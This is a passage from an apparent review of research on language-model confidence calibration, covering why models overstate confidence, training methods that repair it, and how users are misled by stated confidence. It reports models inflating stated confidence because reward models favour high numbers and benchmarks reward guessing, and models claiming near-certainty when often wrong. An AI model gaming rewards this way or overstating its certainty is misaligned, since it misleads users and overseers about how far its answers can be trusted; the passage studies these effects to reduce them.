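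Some of this extra confidence might be reasonable in ordinary use, because an answer that a model has chosen is more likely to be right than an option picked at random. But in the main test the researchers supplied the answers, and the model would not have given most of them. The gap was smaller on questions without listed options, averaging about 8 to 20 points. The prompts for percentages also differed slightly, asking about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

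The same effect may have contributed to Michael and colleagues' HaluEval result, in which Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence in ready-made answers that the prompt presented as the model's own.

The models were more confident in their "own" answers, whether right or wrong, so this bias can't explain low confidence in right answers. Moving an answer to the user's turn improves calibration because it lowers confidence generally, including in right answers.

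### Reward models that favour high numbers

One proposed cause of overconfidence is the way developers train models to please users. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models respond to stated confidence. They added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3), to each answer from a standard test of reward models. The reward models tended to rate the same answer higher when it came with a high confidence score, whether people had chosen or rejected that answer. A language model could therefore earn more reward by stating higher confidence without improving its answer.

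It is less clear how much overconfidence this bias produces in practice. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary reward training worsens calibration, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, the training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in 9 of 12 comparisons. On school maths problems with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 100% both before and after training, so the model must have been stating close to 100% confidence even before reward training. Its earlier tuning on example answers had already made it overconfident.

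Leng and colleagues got better evidence for the bias when they added requests for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the biased reward model. The resulting model got 77% of a set of common-sense questions right with an ECE of 0.22, so it was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. Its AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.58 after ordinary reward training.

They then corrected the reward. If $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the corrected reward is

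$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer worth 2 earns 2.8 with 90% confidence but only 1.2 with 10% confidence. An answer worth 0 earns −0.8 with 90% confidence and 0.8 with 10%. The formula favours high confidence in better-than-average answers and low confidence in worse ones. But it is not a proper scoring rule, because the best confidence to give is always 100% or 0%.

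On the common-sense questions, this correction lowered the ECE from 0.17 to 0.05, while the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The model was less confident overall but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The original bias favours high numbers regardless of answer quality, so it can explain high confidence in wrong answers but also predicts high confidence in right ones.

### Probability that collapses onto one answer

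Token probabilities can also become too extreme during training. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A model that matched their preferences would split its probability between the two 70 to 30, but preference training tends to push the split closer to 100 to 0. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this *preference collapse* and argue that it also makes the model put nearly all its probability on one letter in multiple-choice questions.

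Xiao and colleagues tested four open models that had undergone preference training and had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20. Further training on 3,000 questions with the correct answer letters lowered their ECEs to between 0.02 and 0.07 and slightly raised accuracy. This shows that the miscalibration can be repaired, but it is only indirect evidence for collapse. They deliberately chose poorly calibrated models, and they mention that the official tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests. The further training also used questions from the same sets as the main test.

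If training has pushed the logits too far apart, shrinking the differences between them should improve calibration. *Temperature scaling* does this by dividing every logit by the same number. If the logits of two options differ by 4, the more likely option has a probability of 98%, and dividing both logits by 4 lowers that to 73%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Xiao and colleagues' Llama model from 0.20 to 0.11. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that the best divisor for GPT-4o was 4.1, so the original probabilities were far too extreme.

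Collapse raises the probability of whichever option the model chooses, so it raises confidence when that option is right. If the correct option loses its probability, the model no longer chooses it, so collapse doesn't produce low confidence in right answers. Xiao and colleagues report that their repair greatly reduced overconfidence in wrong answers and slightly increased confidence in right ones. Training on the correct letters would probably have caused that increase anyway, so it is only weak evidence that the models had been a little too unsure when right.

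### Scoring that rewards guessing

Many exams give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one, so students do best by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks for language models have the same flaw. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that admits uncertainty will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses, so developers who aim for high scores will favor models that guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

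In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, his talk on the same work, Vempala proposes giving one point for a right answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for a wrong answer. The GRACE matches used similar scoring.

Like the hallucination rate, this argument is about whether a model answers, not how sure it is. The incentive to guess can explain why models give so many wrong answers, as they did in GRACE, but it should also lead them to give more right ones.

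In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B, an open base model, to reason before answering, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. When asked for its confidence, the trained model must have stated nearly 100% every time, because its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as its error rate.

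On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed but the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Adding each ECE to the accuracy suggests that average confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100%. The model was never asked for its confidence during training, so overstating it wasn't directly rewarded. The rise was a side effect of training, and the incentive to guess doesn't fully explain it.

### Components that inflate stated confidence

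*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for overconfidence inside the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each layer of these models has *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, and a block that processes each token separately. The researchers had the models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They compared each model's logits for high and low numbers just before it wrote its rating.

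They replaced each of the model's wrong answers with the correct one, kept the rest of the conversation the same, and looked for components whose activity changed the preference for high numbers. They concentrated on cases where the correct answer made the model much *less* confident. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the effect. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

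Zhao and colleagues then altered the activity of ten components while each model rated all its answers, right and wrong. They subtracted the typical difference in activity between the original and replaced answers, multiplied by an adjustable strength. At the best strength, the ECE on questions about less well-known facts fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. On MMLU, it fell from 0.28 to 0.19 for Qwen and from 0.17 to 0.07 for Llama.

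A lower ECE did not always mean more informative confidence. For Llama on the factual questions, increasing the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger change probably made the ratings more alike and less useful for picking out right answers.

The components do not seem to detect errors. For Qwen, replacing a wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer lowered the preference for high numbers almost as much as replacing it with the correct one (by 7.7, compared with 8.5), and the search found the same ten components. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components raise confidence in whatever the model has answered, which fits the bias towards "own" answers that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. This doesn't explain why a model would be unsure of a right answer. Zhao and colleagues tested only tuned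 models, so we can't tell whether tuning created these components or base models already have them.

### Whether confidence drives the choice to abstain

*Causal Evidence* describes experiments on how models decide whether to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 difficult four-option questions and got 63.7% right. It was then given the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and said that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, answered correctly 30.0% of the time and answered incorrectly 13.4% of the time.

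If its choice among the four options stayed the same, GPT-4o committed to 47% of its right answers and 37% of its wrong ones. As in GRACE, the model committed to fewer than half of its right answers. Part of the reason is that GPT-4o withheld many answers that were probably right. The researchers estimated that it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its token probability, after temperature scaling, was 77%. The prompt encouraged this caution, so the low hit rate isn't evidence that GPT-4o's confidence was too low.

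The threshold was also gradual, as GPT-4o sometimes answered when its confidence was below 77% and abstained when it was above. Its decisions to answer or abstain are therefore a poorer guide to correctness than its confidence. The token probabilities from the first round separated right answers from wrong ones well, with a reported AUROC of 0.90.

In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only when its confidence was above a stated threshold. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but the researchers estimated from a fitted model that it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. This caution is one of the few mechanisms in these studies that could make a model look unsure of right answers.

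To test whether confidence causes the choice to answer or abstain, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They took the average difference in activity between questions the model was confident about and questions it was not, and added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. Without this intervention, the model abstained 28.2% of the time.

| Change | Abstained | Right, out of all questions | Wrong, out of all questions |
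|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest reduction in confidence | 66.5% | about 20% | about 14% |
| Strongest increase in confidence | 7.0% | about 50% | about 43% |

Raising the model's confidence led it to give more right answers and more wrong ones, much as a lower threshold for answering would. The experiment can't fully separate higher confidence from a lower threshold, because the researchers measured confidence by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining. The intervention may therefore have made the model less inclined to abstain as well as more confident in its answer.

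### Whether models hold a better signal than they state

After Damani and colleagues trained Qwen with right-or-wrong rewards, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). The average token probability of its answers separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.72, but was still badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence in almost all its answers, and this stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability across possible first tokens of the answer had an AUROC of 0.70. Cacioli also trained *probes*, simple statistical models that predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The best probe had an AUROC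 of 0.84 on new questions.

A probe learns from answers that a researcher has already marked as right or wrong, so its success shows only that the model contains information about correctness. The model may be unable to use that information. Sometimes there is also little to extract. In *Causal Evidence*, a probe on Gemma 3 27B reached only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token probability. That probe used activity from just before the model answered, while Cacioli's best probe used activity from the end of the answer, on different questions. A model may contain more information about whether an answer is right after writing it.

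### Training better stated confidence

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state more informative confidence. Before collecting any results, he published a plan with his method and criteria for success. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. For each question, Cacioli set a target confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. As planned, he trained the model only on questions where its most common answer was correct.

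The planned experiment failed, with AUROC falling from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy on new questions from 57% to 50%. The filter left out questions the model usually got wrong, which removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model could learn to give 95% confidence every time.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions. This made the model much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUROC to 0.77, while training with the same confidence levels randomly shuffled among the questions left it at 0.50. Accuracy again fell to 50%. The model stated either 5% or 95% confidence for almost every answer, and was right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%. These figures put its average confidence at about 75% when right and 26% when wrong, but it gave more than a fifth of its right answers only 5% confidence. The result needs repeating because it comes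 from an unplanned analysis of one small model.

Cacioli compares the trained model with the ten samples themselves, which had an AUROC of 0.999. That comparison is misleading because the samples are scored by how many were correct, which requires the answer key. If a model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its samples would agree perfectly but score zero.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their model stated a confidence *q* with each answer, and they subtracted its squared error from the usual reward. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

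$$\text{reward} = y - (q-y)^2$$

Suppose the model's most likely answer has a 40% chance of being right. Stating 40% confidence gives an average reward of 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16, while stating 100% gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. When stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is the square of the chance of being right, so the model always does best by choosing its most likely answer. Other proper scoring rules can remove this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, the average reward for the same answer at 40% confidence would be about −0.27, so the model would do better by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, for a reward of zero.

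| Training reward | Right | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, minus squared error | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The new reward improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy, although the ECE on other question sets was still substantial. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) starts from the same reward to train models to reason about several possible answers.

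This reward penalises low confidence in right answers as well as high confidence in wrong ones, but training with it lowered the model's confidence in both. Before this training, the model stated nearly 100% confidence whether it was right or wrong. If we treat the trained model as perfectly calibrated, its accuracy and its Brier score of 0.21 imply an average confidence of about 66% when right and 55% when wrong. Its confidence in right answers fell by about a third because it could not distinguish them from wrong ones well enough to justify higher confidence.

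## What people conclude from a model's confidence

Chatbot users see an answer, the tone of its explanation and sometimes a stated confidence, but rarely the token probabilities. If the tone or stated confidence is too high or too low, it can mislead them even when the token probabilities are well calibrated. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's explanations convey its token-based confidence to people.

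GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions with short answers. The measure of a model's confidence was the probability of the chosen letter for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for trivia. Each model then explained its answers. In the first experiment, 122 people read the questions, answers and explanations, without seeing the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

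| Model | ECE: model | ECE: people, default wording | ECE: people, matched wording | AUROC: model | AUROC: people, default wording | AUROC: people, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

People who saw the default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the token probabilities separated the two fairly well. People's calibration error on the multiple-choice questions came mainly from trusting the models too much.

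The choice of questions may have exaggerated this excess trust. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that spread the model's confidence evenly from low to high, which left out many easy ones. GPT-4o mini got 85% right on a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% on the questions people saw. Someone who expected its usual 85% would have looked overconfident by 22 points. But PaLM 2's accuracy hardly changed (51% before selection and 50% after), and people's calibration error was largest for that model, so selection can't explain the whole result.

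### Matching the words to the probability

In a second experiment, 179 people read model-written explanations that included the phrase "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" about the answer. People were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. The phrases were unrelated to the models' token probabilities, because the researchers had each model write all three versions for every question.

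To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations that already matched. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and "sure" ones when it was above 75%. These ratings produced the "matched wording" columns in the table. The improvement is therefore simulated, and they chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. But the GPT-3.5 figures averaged over all the cut-offs they tried (an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649) were still better than those with default explanations.

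Matched wording helped people see when to doubt the model, but their own answers did not improve, because they didn't know enough to replace the model's answer with a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

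People also trusted GPT-3.5's longer explanations more, but these didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones had 34, and the briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People's average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version, which is not a reliable difference. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences may make models more convincing than their accuracy justifies.

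### Seeing an answer before revising one's own

In their second experiment, Sun and colleagues tested how a model's answer affects people's confidence in their own answers. Their main analysis covers 1,161 people. Each person answered ten yes/no questions, rated their confidence, and then could revise both the answers and the ratings. One group got no help. Another saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third also saw the model's stated confidence.

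| Group | Right: before | Right: after | Confidence: before | Confidence: after | Overconfidence: before | Overconfidence: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% | 3.7 points | 8.7 points |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% | 6.1 points | 14.6 points |

After allowing for the small changes in the group without help, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 points and overconfidence by 4.2. Seeing the model's confidence as well raised accuracy by 7.1 points and overconfidence by 7.6. The difference in accuracy between these two groups could be due to chance, but the difference in overconfidence was statistically significant, so showing the model's confidence mainly made people surer.

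People changed most when they were unsure at first. On questions where a person's initial confidence was below the median, seeing the answer and the model's confidence raised accuracy by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1. Where initial confidence was above the median, the changes were about 3 and 2 points. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 27 people whose first answer differed from an AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% when they were most confident.

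Most of the added overconfidence came from answers in which the model stated 80% to 90% confidence. These answers did not make people more accurate, but they raised overconfidence by 13 points when people saw only the answer and by 16 when they also saw the model's confidence. The models were right only about half the time when they stated 90% confidence or less. Answers with higher stated confidence raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points and had much less effect on overconfidence. In the roughly one-fifth of cases where both the person and the model were relatively unsure, seeing the model's answer slightly lowered accuracy and raised overconfidence by about 20 points.

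The size of this problem depends on the model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers and got about 82% right. A user who took the stated confidence literally would overestimate the model's accuracy by about 16 points. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, or mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

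### Other ways to show confidence

Showing users the token probabilities does not necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw no confidence information, some saw one stated confidence figure for the whole answer, and some saw a figure for each step of the argument. Others saw each word shaded red by how improbable it was.

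Shading the less probable words raised people's agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, but none of the three displays significantly changed the accuracy of their final answers. The shading may have raised agreement without improving accuracy because most words in a fluent answer are probable, whether or not the answer is true, so they have little shading and look reliable. Showing a confidence figure for each step made people check less. They clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no confidence information.

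People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and percentages had a small effect on how people judged an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

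### Learning to correct for it

People can learn to correct for a model's overconfidence if they find out when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether a simulated AI was right, using only its confidence, and told them after each of 50 judgments whether they were correct. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten judgments to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, it rose from 62% to 88%. When the AI was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

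However, an ideal judge could have used the simulated AI's confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. People therefore only had to learn what level of confidence separated the two. Feedback would help them less with a model that states 95% confidence for every answer.

People who get no feedback may not notice that an adviser is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed difficult reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. For many everyday questions to a chatbot,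 people get no such feedback or get it too late.

### Which error costs more

In two experiments, an AI's overconfidence and underconfidence made its advice less helpful by about the same amount. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, then showed them advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when the AI's confidence averaged 70%. When its confidence averaged 80%, the gain fell to 7.2 points because people followed more wrong advice. When it averaged 60%, the gain was 6.5 points because they rejected more correct advice. Most people did not notice that the AI's confidence was too high or too low.

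That experiment changed the AI's confidence in general, whereas *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) compared confident wrong answers with doubtful right ones. People bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI was right. After ten ordinary answers, one group saw five confident errors and another saw five right answers given with low confidence. Over the next 45 ordinary answers, the first group earned about 4.0 cents per question and the second 4.2, compared with 5.2 for people who had seen neither. Confident errors reduced people's bets more, but they also made the AI less accurate, so confidence alone may not explain the greater loss of trust.

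The people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought high confidence in a wrong answer was much worse than low confidence in a right one. They found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable, while confident errors would put them off using the system.

In the photograph task, following bad advice and rejecting good advice were equally harmful, since each could lose one answer. Outside experiments, one error is often worse than the other. Suppose checking an answer takes five minutes and always reveals a mistake, while acting on a wrong answer wastes an hour. Trusting one wrong answer then wastes as much time as twelve unnecessary checks. But an accurate model gives far more right answers than wrong ones, so unnecessary checks can add up. If it gets 90 of 100 answers right, checking them all takes 500 minutes and checking none wastes 600. If it gets 95 right, checking none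 wastes only 300 minutes, so users lose more time if the model makes them doubt every answer than if it makes them trust every answer. When a mistake could cause serious injury, even an accurate model's answers are worth checking.

The cost of overconfidence also depends on how strongly people act on it. Sun and colleagues give a mathematical model of someone who invests in a project that pays only if their answer is right. In a simple version, investing an amount $e$ costs $e^2/2$ and earns $e$ if the answer is right. The investment that looks best to the person is then equal to their confidence. If $a$ is their accuracy and $b$ their overconfidence, the expected profit is

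$$\text{profit} = a(a+b) - \frac{(a+b)^2}{2} = \frac{a^2-b^2}{2}$$

Overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size therefore reduce the profit equally. For people who saw both the answer and the model's confidence, the profit calculated from their average accuracy and overconfidence rises from 0.193 before they saw them to 0.234 after, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the added overconfidence.

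The result changes if people raise their investment more steeply as they become surer. If the cost is $e^{1.25}/1.25$, the investment that looks best is the fourth power of confidence. The same group's profit then falls from 0.017 to 0.012, while the profit of the people who saw only the answer rises from 0.019 to 0.025. With this cost, someone who is right 70% of the time loses about 69% of the possible profit by being 85% confident, but only 29% by being 55% confident. These calculations apply each group's averages to every answer, so they illustrate the argument rather than measure real losses.
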